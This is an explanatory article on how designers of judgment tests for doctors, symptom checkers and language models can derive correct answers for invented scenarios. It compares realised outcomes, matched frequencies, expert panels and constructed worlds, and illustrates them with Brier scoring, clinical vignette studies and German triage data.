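# Matching Invented Test Scenarios to Real Records to Obtain Correct Answers

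## Invented scenarios and where their correct answers can come from

In tests of judgment, a scenario is a written description of a case, invented or adapted from life, about which somebody has to answer a question, such as whether a student will pass an exam or whether a patient has a disease. In medicine, such a description is called a vignette, and clinical researchers have long given vignettes to doctors. Researchers now also give scenarios to large language models, AI systems that read and write text, to find out how well the models estimate probabilities or judge a case. To score the responses, the tester needs an answer key, but a made-up case does not come with one. A possible remedy is to find records of real cases, which include their features and outcomes, that resemble the scenario, and to use those outcomes as the correct answer. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts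 as a resemblance.

Designers still have good reasons to invent cases. Everyone who takes the test reads about the same patient in the same words, which no clinic can arrange, and the test's author can change one detail while keeping the rest fixed. *Applying Nociplastic Pain Criteria in Chronic Musculoskeletal Conditions*, a vignette study of criteria for diagnosing a type of chronic pain, adds that written cases can combine features that occur together too rarely to study easily in practice. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) points out that a wholly synthetic mental-health test set contains no real patient's data, so neither US health-privacy law nor ethics-board review restricts sharing it.

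Invented scenarios sacrifice some realism. *Evidencing general acceptability of open-label placebo use for tackling overtreatment*, which used fictitious patients, acknowledges that people may choose differently in real life than in a hypothetical scenario. A bigger problem for anyone who wants to mark answers right or wrong is that an invented patient has no real outcome to check answers against.

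### How far a test can go without a key

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, accepted that loss and designed their benchmark to work despite it. Their main test has sixty scenarios, ten in each of six domains: everyday life, academic work, projects, business, public policy and health habits. Under their rules, reasonable estimates should fall between 20% and 80%, and no scenario may state a base rate (the overall frequency of the event) or allow the reader to compute an answer. They left out dates, elections, named entities and region-specific institutions so that the text would not become dated or hard to translate. Neither form of the question may sound leading.

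Each scenario carries two questions, one about the good outcome and one about the bad. In one scenario, a university student faces a final exam. The student went to most of the classes and has revised for the exam, but knows some topics less well than others. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, put the chance of passing at 72 out of 100 and, when asked separately, the chance of failing at 20. The two should add up to 100 but add up to 92. Cho and Koshiyama measure the gap with a signed score called Skew, which is the first answer minus what the second answer implies for the same event. For this pair, Skew is 72 − (100 − 20) = −8, which indicates pessimism. Over all sixty pairs, the same model's Skew was +10.0, which indicates optimism. By this measure, fourteen of the sixteen models tested were optimistic and two were pessimistic.

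None of this needs an answer key, because a rule of probability fixes what the two answers must add up to. Some framing tests work the same way. When Cho and Koshiyama changed "a person" to "you" or "a close friend", the estimates should have stayed the same, and those of the two models they tested moved by less than two points. Their other framing test is harder to interpret. They added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario, for instance that a founder has ten years of industry experience, or has never run a startup. The difference between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. But experience is evidence, so the estimate should change. Whether 20 points is too much depends on how much more often experienced founders succeed, which no rule of probability can supply.

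Cho and Koshiyama say that Skew measures internal consistency, not distance from the truth. They depart from this once, when they call Claude Sonnet's estimates of bad outcomes "near-accurate" and its estimates of good outcomes too low, judging both against 50, the middle of the scale. Sonnet's averages were about 43 for good outcomes and 49 for bad ones. If good outcomes really followed in 43% of such cases and bad ones in 57%, the estimates of good outcomes would be right and the estimates of bad outcomes would be too low. The sixty scenarios have no known answers, so there is no way to tell from them which reading is correct. Fifteen control items do have known answers, because the text states the rate or the answer follows from arithmetic (a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants; a card is a heart), and every model answered them correctly. This shows that the models can read a number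 from the text or work out a simple one, but little about how they estimate one.

Consistency can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) measured both on 1,000 small artificial populations whose exact probabilities could be calculated. When asked for the full spread of outcomes, one system, Kev, came closer to the exact probabilities overall than another, Jev. But when asked about an event and its opposite, Kev gave two answers that missed adding up to 1 by 0.51 on average, against 0.09 for Jev. Ranking the systems by this kind of consistency would have put them in the wrong order. Two different probabilities for one event cannot both be correct, so disagreement does prove some error, but it accounted for only 11% to 52% of the average error in such pairs, depending on the system. The paired answers shared the rest of the error, which a consistency check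 cannot detect.

Adding an answer key to OptimismBench afterwards would not be easy either, because the rules that make its scenarios usable in many settings also remove many of the details that could be matched to a record. The exam scenario, for example, gives no subject, country or pass mark, and few registries are likely to note that some topics felt less familiar than others.

### Four sources of an answer

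A more promising scenario involves a 58-year-old woman who is obese, has high blood pressure, exercises, and rates her own health as good. The question is how likely she is to have diabetes. She and every figure given for her, here or later, are invented for illustration. But health surveys cover her features, so she is useful for comparing the four possible sources of a correct answer.

The simplest source of a correct answer is a realised outcome, meaning what happened in one real case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) scores models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. These answers are factual, but each records only whether something happened, not how probable it was. If a real woman of this description turns out to have diabetes, that does not show that 30% was a bad estimate for her. Dai,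 Tang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *ProbabilityBench*, noting that each real case displays a single result and leaves the underlying probability unknown. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) add in *ForecastBench-Sim* that live questions can take months to settle, that rare events supply few examples, and that nobody can observe what would have followed from a different choice. A purely invented case has no realised outcome, so the designer has to start from a real case and adapt it.

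A matched frequency uses a group of real cases instead of a single one. The designer chooses the group, called a reference class, and takes the share of its records in which the event occurred as the scenario's correct probability. If 300 of 1,000 surveyed women who fit the description had diabetes, the key for the 58-year-old would be 30%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) built keys this way in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using heart records from a New York medical centre and a large US telephone survey on health. They describe the true probability as the fraction of positive diagnoses among people who share the stated features, though their appendix shows that they computed the final figures from a statistical network fitted to the same records. They kept only combinations of features shared by at least 100 people. The survey covers everything the scenario says about the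 woman: sex, age band, body-mass category, blood pressure, recent exercise and self-rated health.

The result is a probability rather than a one or a zero, estimated from what happened to real people. The group may differ from the woman in ways that matter, and another designer might choose a different group and get a different share. The matching error is the difference between the matched frequency and the true frequency among cases that fit the scenario as written, and it can't be determined from the matched frequency alone.

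Where no suitable records exist, a designer can ask experts and use the answer they agree on, called a panel answer. Five diabetes specialists might settle on 25% for the woman. Panel answers are available for almost any scenario, but a test scored against them measures agreement with the experts, who may share a mistake. A related study with ordinary people in place of experts gives some idea of how consistent such answers are. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected 25 to 30 judgments on each of 210 short inferences, such as whether crops perished after a drought. The average ratings were very stable, correlating at 0.98 with those of a fresh group that rated thirty of the items again. But individual raters agreed closely only on items they found very likely or very unlikely, and never on a middling probability. If experts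 behave the same way, which the study did not test, they would agree least on middling probabilities, where an answer key is most useful for testing probability judgment.

The fourth source is a constructed world, an artificial setting. The designer writes its rules, which determine the probability. Dai and colleagues calculate the probability exactly from the rules, while Lee and colleagues run a simulation about 1,000 times from the same starting point and count how often the event occurs. The resulting answer key has little or no error, but it applies only to the constructed world. If a designer invents a population in which 30% of women like this one have diabetes, that figure is not evidence about real 58-year-old women.

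Of the four sources, only matched frequency gives an invented scenario a graded probability based on recorded outcomes. Whether this advantage outweighs the matching error depends on how the test uses the answer key.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Two ideas recur in scoring probabilities. The first is calibration. A set of probability judgments is calibrated if events happen as often as predicted: among all the cases to which a model gives 30%, the event occurs in 30%. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), grouping them by stated probability and checking how often it rained in each group. Calibration is a property of the whole set, so it cannot be judged from a single answer. A model can also be calibrated and useless. In an artificial peer-review world that Dai and colleagues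 built, about 24% of papers are accepted, so a model that answered 24% for every paper would be perfectly calibrated without using any information about the individual papers. Similarly, a model that gave every adult the national diabetes rate would give the 58-year-old no information specific to her.

The Brier score grades each answer separately by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. These squares are then averaged over cases. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, 0 is a perfect score, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squares for both outcomes, such as rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and its scores are twice as large.

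Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to hedge or play the system, and a small sum shows that he got one. Suppose that a model's honest estimate for the woman is 0.30. By its own lights there is a 0.30 chance that she has diabetes and a 0.70 chance that she does not. Its expected score for three possible reports is:

- report 0.30: 0.30 × (1 − 0.30)² + 0.70 × (0 − 0.30)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21
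- report 0.20: 0.30 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.70 × (0 − 0.20)² = 0.192 + 0.028 = 0.22
- report 0.40: 0.30 × (1 − 0.40)² + 0.70 × (0 − 0.40)² = 0.108 + 0.112 = 0.22

Reporting a probability above or below the honest estimate makes the expected score worse. If the honest estimate is p and the report is x, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², and the second term is zero only when x = p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, point out that the plain, unsquared difference is not proper. In the woman's case, it would give an honest report an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of zero a penalty of only 0.30.

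Predd and colleagues also prove a result relevant to OptimismBench: for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them scores better however events turn out. GPT-5.4's answers of 72 and 20 for the student break those rules. Replacing them with 76 and 24 improves the summed score by 0.0032 whether the student passes or fails. This improvement may be tiny compared with the remaining error. If students like this one pass 40% of the time, the repaired answers are each off by 36 points.

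The same squared difference works when the key is itself a probability. Lee and colleagues score most of their yes-or-no questions this way and call the result the excess Brier score, because it leaves out the p(1 − p) part, which no forecaster could have avoided. Against a key of 0.30, an answer of 0.30 scores 0 and an answer of 0.40 scores 0.01. Suppose two models give those answers, 0.30 is the true figure, and they are scored on one real woman instead. If she has diabetes, which will happen 30% of the time, the worse model gets the better (lower) score, 0.36 against 0.49. It takes many women to detect the better model's average advantage of 0.01, whereas a correct key shows it on a single question.

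However, the key has to be correct. If the matched frequency were 0.40 when the true figure was 0.30, the better model would lose by 0.01 on this scenario every time anyone ran the test. The luck of single outcomes averages out as cases accumulate, but an error in the key remains no matter how many models answer the question or how many times one model answers it.

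## How clinical vignette studies obtain their answers

Medicine has a long history of vignette studies, but researchers seldom build the answer key by looking up similar patients and counting what happened to them. Some calculate an answer from published averages, some ask physicians to agree on one, and some take it from existing software. Even studies that begin with real patients may leave those patients' outcomes out of the key.

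### Answers calculated from published studies

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, wanted to know whether practitioners understand how likely common diagnoses are. Between June 2018 and November 2019 they offered a survey to 723 people working in US primary care, and 553 answered every question. Just over half of these were residents, meaning doctors still in training. The survey described four patients:

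- a previously healthy 35-year-old woman who smokes and has had five days of fatigue, a productive cough, worsening breathlessness, a temperature of up to 38.9°C and reduced breath sounds low on the right side (possible pneumonia)
- a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms or specific risk factors (possible breast cancer)
- a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors (possible cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle)
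- a 65-year-old man with osteoarthritis who has noticed foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty in passing it (possible urinary tract infection)

For each patient, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before any test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The tests were a chest X-ray, a mammogram, an exercise stress test and a urine culture.

Morgan and colleagues completed the answer key after finalising the survey. They first looked for recent systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies. Where the reviews were old, they also considered newer studies, and where there were no reviews, they averaged the studies that guidelines commonly cite, using weights they agreed on. The panel of physicians who oversaw the project, and are also among its authors, then examined the evidence, raised questions and settled the final answers. The key therefore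 combines published frequencies with the panel's agreement about which ones to use.

The key's range for the probability of pneumonia is 25–42% before a chest X-ray and 46–65% after a positive one. A standard calculation links the two ranges. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, so a probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 0.33. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds, and the key's ratio for a positive chest X-ray is 2.57. Multiplying 0.33 by 2.57 gives odds of 0.86, or a probability of 46%. The same calculation turns 42% into 65%. An error in the starting range therefore also makes the later answers wrong.

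The starting range is also the hardest part to find. Morgan and colleagues note that medicine has no standard method for estimating the probability of disease before a test, and that for many conditions the information needed is hard to find. The 35-year-old's description includes her age, smoking, temperature, heart rate, length of illness and breath sounds. A published average is unlikely to come from patients who match her on all of these, and nobody checked the answer against records of individual patients who do.

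Two years later, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). They ran the same prompt 100 times per case and compared the spread of answers with that of the 553 human answers, using the same answer key. The table gives median answers, in per cent.

| Case | Stage | Key (Morgan and colleagues) | Practitioners | GPT-4 (Rodman and colleagues) |
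|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | before test | 25–42 | 80 | 72 |
| | after positive | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
| | after negative | 10–19 | 50 | 25 |
| Breast cancer | before test | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1–2 |
| | after positive | 3–9 | 50 | 8 |
| | after negative | under 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | before test | 1–4.4 | 10 | 3 |
| | after positive | 2–11 | 70 | 69 |
| | after negative | 0.43–2.5 | 5 | 5 |
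| Urinary infection | before test | 0–1 | 20 | 26 |
| | after positive | 0–8.3 | 80 | 90 |
| | after negative | 0–0.11 | 5 | 5 |

(For breast cancer before testing, Rodman and colleagues print a median of 1% but put both quartiles at 2%, which cannot all be right.)

The practitioners' medians are above the key in every row. Morgan and colleagues attribute most of this to the estimates before testing, and checked this by calculating the likelihood ratio each practitioner had implicitly used. For a positive chest X-ray, the median ratio was 4.8, against 2.6 in the evidence. For a positive stress test, it was 21, against 2.0 to 2.7, so practitioners also misjudged that test. The errors could affect treatment, since 72.5% said they would give antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray.

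GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the practitioners before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, it did better for breast cancer, about the same for pneumonia and ischaemia, and worse for urinary infection. Part of its advantage came from giving similar answers each time. For example, before the urine test, its median answer was further from the answer key than the practitioners' median, but its average error was 26.2 points compared with their 32.2, because many practitioners gave very high answers.

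These averages also depend on how Rodman and colleagues handled the ranges. They report errors both in points and as percentages of the correct answer. For pneumonia before testing, the two measures agree only if the correct answer is taken to be 33.5%, the midpoint of 25–42%. A model that answered 42% would then have had an error of 8.5 points, even though the key allows that answer. Such a range also cannot show which of two models answering 28% and 40% is more accurate, since either might be closer to the true figure.

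### When two keys disagree

The urinary case has a different weakness, which is that its answer depends on how infection is defined. Rodman and colleagues explain that the question presented the case as an infection, although the man had asymptomatic bacteriuria, which means bacteria in the urine without symptoms of infection. Some practitioners noticed this, but GPT-4 did not. A positive culture does show bacteria, so a respondent who answered 90% may have been right about the bacteria but wrong to call them an infection. Morgan and colleagues suggest that high estimates may reflect a change in the definition over time. More records would not fix the problem unless the people who coded the diagnoses had used the definition in the answer key.

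Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul and took the correct answers from national and international guidelines. They too found overestimates throughout. But the probability of pneumonia before testing is 5% in their answer key and 25–42% in Morgan and colleagues'. The Istanbul physicians' median answer was 20%, which is four times the Istanbul figure and slightly below the American range. Some of the gap between the keys may come from a different patient in the adapted scenario. However, the keys also differ on the X-ray. In the Istanbul key, a positive result raises the probability only from 5% to 6.2%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, half the American figure.

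Elsewhere the answer keys match more closely than they should. For urinary infection, Ataç and colleagues use the same ranges as Morgan's study: 0–1%, 0–8.3% and 0–0.11%. But their test was a urinalysis rather than a culture, and they describe their infectious cases as symptomatic, whereas Morgan's range is for a man whose urine smells but who has no pain or difficulty urinating. A different test would be very unlikely to give the same figures to the second decimal place.

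One of their COVID-19 answers also looks doubtful. The answer key gives the probability of infection as 45–56% before a PCR test and 0.04% after a negative result. Both figures can be right only if the test misses fewer than one infected person in 2,000. If the second figure was meant to be 4%, the test would miss 3 to 5 in 100, so a misplaced decimal point is a possible explanation. The physicians' median answer of 50% is 1,250 times as high as 0.04%, but only about twelve times as high as 4%. A designer can find this kind of mistake by checking that the answers before and after a test imply a realistic accuracy for the test, although the check can't show which figure is wrong.

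A clinical decision rule, which turns a short list of findings into a probability, can also supply the answer. *Predicting Pneumonia in Adults with Respiratory Illness* applies one to a 56-year-old man with a cough, a fever of 38.9°C, a fast pulse and crackles in his lungs. He has four of the rule's five predictors, which would give him a 27% probability of pneumonia in ordinary primary care. The paper changes that estimate because he is at a clinic for homeless people, who do not readily seek care. The same symptoms can therefore have different correct answers in different settings, and if a scenario does not mention the setting, its designer has to choose one.

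Some vignettes have no calculable answer because they omit a necessary figure. Morgan and colleagues included a fifth item that gave all the numbers: a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so about 2% of people who test positive have the disease. The practitioners' median answer was 95%, while GPT-4's was 2%. Nobody could calculate the result without the figure of 1 in 1,000. In an earlier trial, physicians had estimated probabilities after a screening test, and one group was not told how common the disease was. In *Post-test Probability According to Prevalence* (2011), Agoritsas, Courvoisier and colleagues replied to a critic who had noticed that this group had no "cannot be determined" option, and agreed that only this group's version of the question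 had no calculable answer.

Early commentary on Morgan's survey seems to have focused more on the doctors than on the answer key. Healio's *Primary care providers overestimate likelihood of disease before, after certain tests* (2021) quotes an invited commentary by Arjun Manrai of Harvard, who took the results as pointing to "new targets for medical education". Manrai and Morgan later worked together on the GPT-4 rerun, which used the same key. The limits that Morgan and colleagues acknowledge are mostly about the survey. For instance, it asked for an estimate before the test result, which may not be how practitioners normally think. Two of their other remarks are relevant to the key. Many respondents worked in academic hospitals, where disease is more common, so their high estimates may partly reflect the patients they see. The survey also described every test result only as positive or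 negative, although a mammogram showing a mass with spiky edges is stronger evidence of cancer than one showing a smooth density.

None of this makes 50% a correct answer for the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, since the key's upper limit is 9%. A rough key is enough to detect errors as large as the practitioners', but testing stronger respondents requires a better one. GPT-4's answer of 8% falls within the key's range, and a newer model's answer of 4% would too, so this key could not distinguish between them.

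### Answers that physicians agree on

Many vignette studies ask for a decision instead of a probability. Symptom checkers, for example, are websites and apps that ask members of the public about their symptoms, suggest possible diagnoses and advise how urgently to seek care (triage). Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, trace the usual test of these tools to a 2015 study by Semigran and colleagues. It used 45 vignettes drawn from medical textbooks and similar material: 15 emergencies, 15 cases for an ordinary doctor's appointment and 15 that people could treat at home. Two physicians rated each case independently and discussed the ones on which they differed, and the ratings they agreed on became the answer key.

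Most later studies followed this procedure, but not all. Kopka and Feufel found answer keys set by one physician, by several physicians, or by the researchers running the study, and others taken from recordings of real consultations such as telephone triage. They recommend that two panels of physicians rate the cases separately and then discuss disagreements until they reach consensus. In *Online Symptom Checkers*, Painter wants studies to specify who sets the key and how, and suggests allowing a range of acceptable urgency. Painter also warns that clinicians who invent cases tend to produce textbook presentations, and that some work for the company whose product is being tested.

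A consensus answer key records what the physicians finally decided but not how often they disagreed, which matters as much. Two physicians who agreed immediately on 44 of 45 vignettes and two who argued over 20 can both produce a key with one label per vignette. Kopka and Feufel ask evaluators to report how well the people who type the cases into the apps agree with one another, but their list of metrics has no equivalent for the physicians who set the answers. Publishing the physicians' ratings from before their discussion would let readers calculate that agreement and see which cases have no clear answer.

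Test results can reveal some weak cases. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2023), in *How suitable are clinical vignettes for the evaluation of symptom checker apps?*, applied methods from educational testing to two published studies. One method was the item-total correlation, which compares success on one case with success on the whole set. Apps that get a case right should normally also do well overall. If the correlation is negative, the better apps are more likely to get that case wrong, which may mean that the text is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. Many vignettes in both studies had very low correlations, and some had negative ones. The reanalysis also found that apps tended to give advice mainly on the easier cases, which inflated their accuracy. Correcting for this changed the rank of most apps.

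Kopka and Feufel recommend removing vignettes with a zero or negative correlation. This filter is sensible, but it only compares the apps with one another and with the key. If the physicians and the best apps are all too cautious about headaches, the headache cases will have positive correlations even though their keyed answers are wrong. The filter could also remove a correctly keyed case if most apps make the same mistake on it. Kopka and Feufel allow for a similar problem when no app solves a vignette, and would keep it if physicians can solve it and the case is clinically plausible.

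### Real patients with agreed answers

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*, tried to make the cases themselves more realistic. They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks of June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and verified physicians reply. Removing duplicates and posts longer than 1,000 characters left 5,388. They drew posts at random and read 526, rejecting those that, for example, needed a photograph or came from someone who had already seen a doctor. They used quotas to keep the mix of symptoms in the final 45 vignettes close to what people enter into symptom checkers. They corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise kept the patients' wording, because any rewriting might change which details appear together.

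A representative design, an idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, draws its test cases from the situation to which the results are meant to apply. Real cases keep the natural links between features, such as the link between age and many diseases, which a designer breaks by varying age freely.

The answers still came from two physicians who rated the posts separately and then discussed their differences. Knowing what later happened to the people who wrote the posts would not have entirely replaced the physicians' judgment, because an outcome does not determine how urgent the symptoms were. Someone with crushing chest pain may turn out to have indigestion and still have been right to call an ambulance. A record could show whether a heart attack followed, but physicians would still have to weigh costs and risks to decide how likely a heart attack must be before a person should call an ambulance.

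Twelve symptom checkers averaged 67.8% correct on the new vignettes, compared with 48.9% on Semigran's, and five language models averaged 67.6%, compared with 57.8%. On the new set, Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh among the symptom checkers, and Meta's Llama 2 rose from last to second among the language models.

The mix of cases changed along with the wording, and either could have raised accuracy. The accuracies that Kopka and colleagues report for each level of urgency fit a new set of 2 emergencies, 30 ordinary appointments and 13 home-care cases, where the old set had 15 of each. The language models were good at recognising ordinary appointments and bad at recognising home care. If their accuracy at each level had stayed the same as on the old vignettes, the new mix alone would have raised their average from 57.8% to 67.0%, nearly all of the observed rise. The same calculation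 raises the symptom checkers' average only from 48.9% to 52.0%, so most of their improvement must have another cause. The new set also provides little evidence about the errors that matter most, because it has only two emergencies.

Hospital cases can supply a correct answer that forum posts do not, because the hospital may later establish what was wrong with the patient. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) argues that multiple-choice medical tests have an unclear relationship to performance in real clinical situations. A later version of this work, by Brodeur and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in April 2026 and included 76 emergency-department cases. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model named the correct diagnosis or something close to it at first triage in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 50.0% to 55.3%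 (38 to 42 patients) for the attending physicians. Physicians rated the answers without knowing which came from the model, so deciding what was close enough still involved human judgment.

A confirmed diagnosis records only what the patient turned out to have, so it can show that a model named the right disease but not that it gave the disease the right probability. Kopka and colleagues add two reservations about vignettes from emergency departments. The patients had all decided to go to hospital, so they differ from people still deciding whether to go. Clinicians had also rewritten the cases from medical notes and may have filtered out details.

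### Vignettes with weights

Neither 45 forum posts nor 76 hospital cases can represent everyone who seeks medical help. In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) started with 3.2 million assessments from a single year of Germany's medical on-call service. Patients reach the service by calling 116117, through its website or at desks shared with hospital emergency departments. In all three settings, structured software makes the assessment by asking about symptoms and recommending how soon the patient needs treatment and where. Seidel and colleagues wanted a set of vignettes small enough for doctors to review, with each vignette weighted by the number of patients it represented.

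Seidel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50,000 assessments and used a language model to turn each set of questions and answers into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then grouped the assessments by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each assessment in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the spread within clusters. Stopping earlier leaves more and narrower clusters. They stopped at 593 clusters, kept the 498 with at least 30 assessments, and added 16 smaller ones that consisted entirely of emergencies. These 514 clusters held 48,400 assessments, 96.8% of the sample.

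Seidel and colleagues then created one case to represent each cluster. The procedure started with the real assessment closest to the cluster's centre and tested replacement answers that occurred in the cluster, first to bring the case closer to the centre, then to answer more questions while keeping it close. The original assessment remained unchanged for 126 clusters. The other 388 representatives, about three-quarters, are composites that match no actual caller. The researchers acknowledge that a composite may combine features that seldom occur together in real patients.

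The weight of a vignette is the number of assessments in its cluster. If a triage tool underestimated the urgency of vignettes with a total weight of 2,420, researchers would estimate that it does so for 5% of the patients in the clusters. They could not make this estimate from an unweighted set of textbook cases. To check whether the weights held beyond the sample, Seidel and colleagues compared the vignettes with the full year of data. They found a close enough vignette for 90.1% of the assessments, and the new weights ranked the vignettes in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.77).

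Reducing a cluster to one case distorts the population. Suppose that 60 women and 40 men report the same kind of back pain. The representative will probably be a woman with a weight of 100, in which case the 40 men are counted as women. In the actual data, women made up 57.4% of the sample but 70.9% of the weighted vignettes. The share of people aged 14 to 49 rose from 39.6% to 47.6%, while the share of children aged 9 to 13 fell from 2.2% to 0.2%. The software had judged that 14.0% of the sampled patients did not need treatment within 24 hours, but only 7.7% of the weighted vignettes received that rating.

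Sex made little difference to the software's advice. When Seidel and colleagues switched the recorded sex in vignettes without sex-specific content, the recommendation changed in only three, all about urinary complaints. Another triage tool might respond differently. Correcting the weights for sex or age would cause a problem, because a weight is meant to show how common a whole pattern of symptoms is. Seidel and colleagues instead suggest publishing the age and sex make-up of each cluster alongside its vignette.

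In the last step, GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, turned each list of answers into prose, under instructions to use everything in the list and add nothing. Three of the researchers divided up 50 vignettes and compared the text with the 761 underlying question-and-answer pairs. They found 1 invented statement, 4 misrepresentations and 24 omissions. Of the omissions, 21 concerned a preliminary question about whether the patient's life was in immediate danger, which the model may have skipped because it was also instructed not to make assessments. Excluding those 21, there were 8 faults, or about one for every 95 pairs.

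That is a good result for the rendering, but a faithful text repeats any problems in the list it was written from. In a preliminary review, medical experts found contradictory timelines, conflicting risk factors and missing details such as how an accident had happened. The text can also be more exact than the data, because the software stores many answers as ranges. When a vignette describes a 2-year-old boy with ear pain of 5 out of 10, the procedure has picked each number from within a range.

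The weights come from counting real assessments, but the urgency ratings come from software rather than from patient outcomes. To rate a finished vignette, Seidel and colleagues fed its answers back into the triage software that had rated the original calls. The new ratings correlated at 0.78 with the average ratings of the clusters. This is evidence that the condensed cases resemble their sources, but a mistake in the software's rules would affect both sets of ratings. Seidel and colleagues also used the ratings to decide where to stop merging and which small clusters to keep. They describe the vignettes as reflecting recorded presentations, not "clinically validated ground truth". Another tool scored against these ratings would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with the German software.

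Five physicians are due to rate the finished vignettes, and any case on which they disagree will be revised, which would give the set a panel answer. Each cluster links a written case to a group of similar real ones, which is almost enough to calculate a matched frequency. But the assessments record only who called, what they reported and what the software advised, so nobody can count how many callers in a cluster proved to be seriously ill.

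## Choosing records that can answer the question

The German triage records lacked the outcomes needed for a matched frequency. To avoid this problem, a designer has to work out what kind of answer the scenario requires, and check that the records contain it, before matching anything.

### Three questions about one defendant

Suppose that police have arrested a 30-year-old man for theft. He has two earlier arrests, and a judge must decide whether to release him until his trial. A designer could ask:

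- a question of fact: if the judge releases him, how likely is he to miss his court hearing?
- a question about experts: would judges release him?
- a question about what to do: should the judge release him?

Records of what happened to similar men after release can settle the question of fact. The question about experts requires records of their decisions. Court records provide these, but they show what judges did, which may differ from what the law required. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges, while GPT-4o ignored it and applied the precedent. An answer key made from the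 judges' rulings would therefore have penalised GPT-4o for following the law wherever sympathy had changed a ruling. That would be fair in a test of predicting judges' rulings but not in a test of legal reasoning.

Records of one kind of judgment can't safely replace records of another, even when a simple rule connects them. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code listed three features, and an item with any of them broke the code. One group of participants said which features were present in a picture or text, while another read the code and said whether the item broke it. The two methods should have given the same answers, but the second group found fewer violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments,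 and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what setting to imagine did not remove the gap.

As with calling an ambulance for chest pain, what to do depends on the harm each choice can cause as well as on how likely the bad outcome is. Suppose that 20% of men like the defendant miss their hearing if released and that detention always prevents this. A judge would have to detain five such men to prevent one missed hearing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad detention is compared with a missed hearing, and outcome records don't contain that comparison. The harms may also fall on different people. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that a lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but the applicant suffers when the lender wrongly refuses a loan.

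The designer can either ask a panel to weigh the harms or state their relative weights in the scenario. If the scenario states that a missed hearing is three times as bad as a detention, releasing the man has an expected harm of 0.20 × 3 = 0.6, against 1 for detaining him, so release is better. The answer follows from the records and the stated weights, but the test no longer measures whether a model can weigh the harms itself.

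### Common faults in outcome records

Even for a question of fact, the records may not measure the outcome the question is about. Health surveys often ask whether a doctor has ever told the respondent that she has diabetes, so women with undiagnosed diabetes answer no. If 300 of 1,000 women like the 58-year-old report diabetes, and the survey misses one case in five, 375 actually have it. The answer key would be 30%, but the correct figure would be 37.5%. Collecting more responses to the same survey would not reduce this error, but comparing some of the answers with blood tests would reveal it. The designer could also change the question to how likely she is to have been diagnosed, which the survey does record.

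Other errors come from people who are missing from the data. A telephone survey is unlikely to reach someone in hospital, so it may make the population look healthier than it is. Comparing the sample's age and sex with census figures can reveal some gaps, but a sample can have the right number of 58-year-old women and still lack the sickest ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that evaluators rarely have a representative sample or data on the ideal outcome.

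Records also describe a particular time and place. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites earlier work, using data from Florida and Kentucky, that found models for predicting reoffending transferred poorly between jurisdictions and needed local retraining. A designer can check whether time and place matter by calculating the matched frequency separately for each year and region. If it varies a lot, the scenario has to name the year and region, or the records have to come from the setting the reader will assume.

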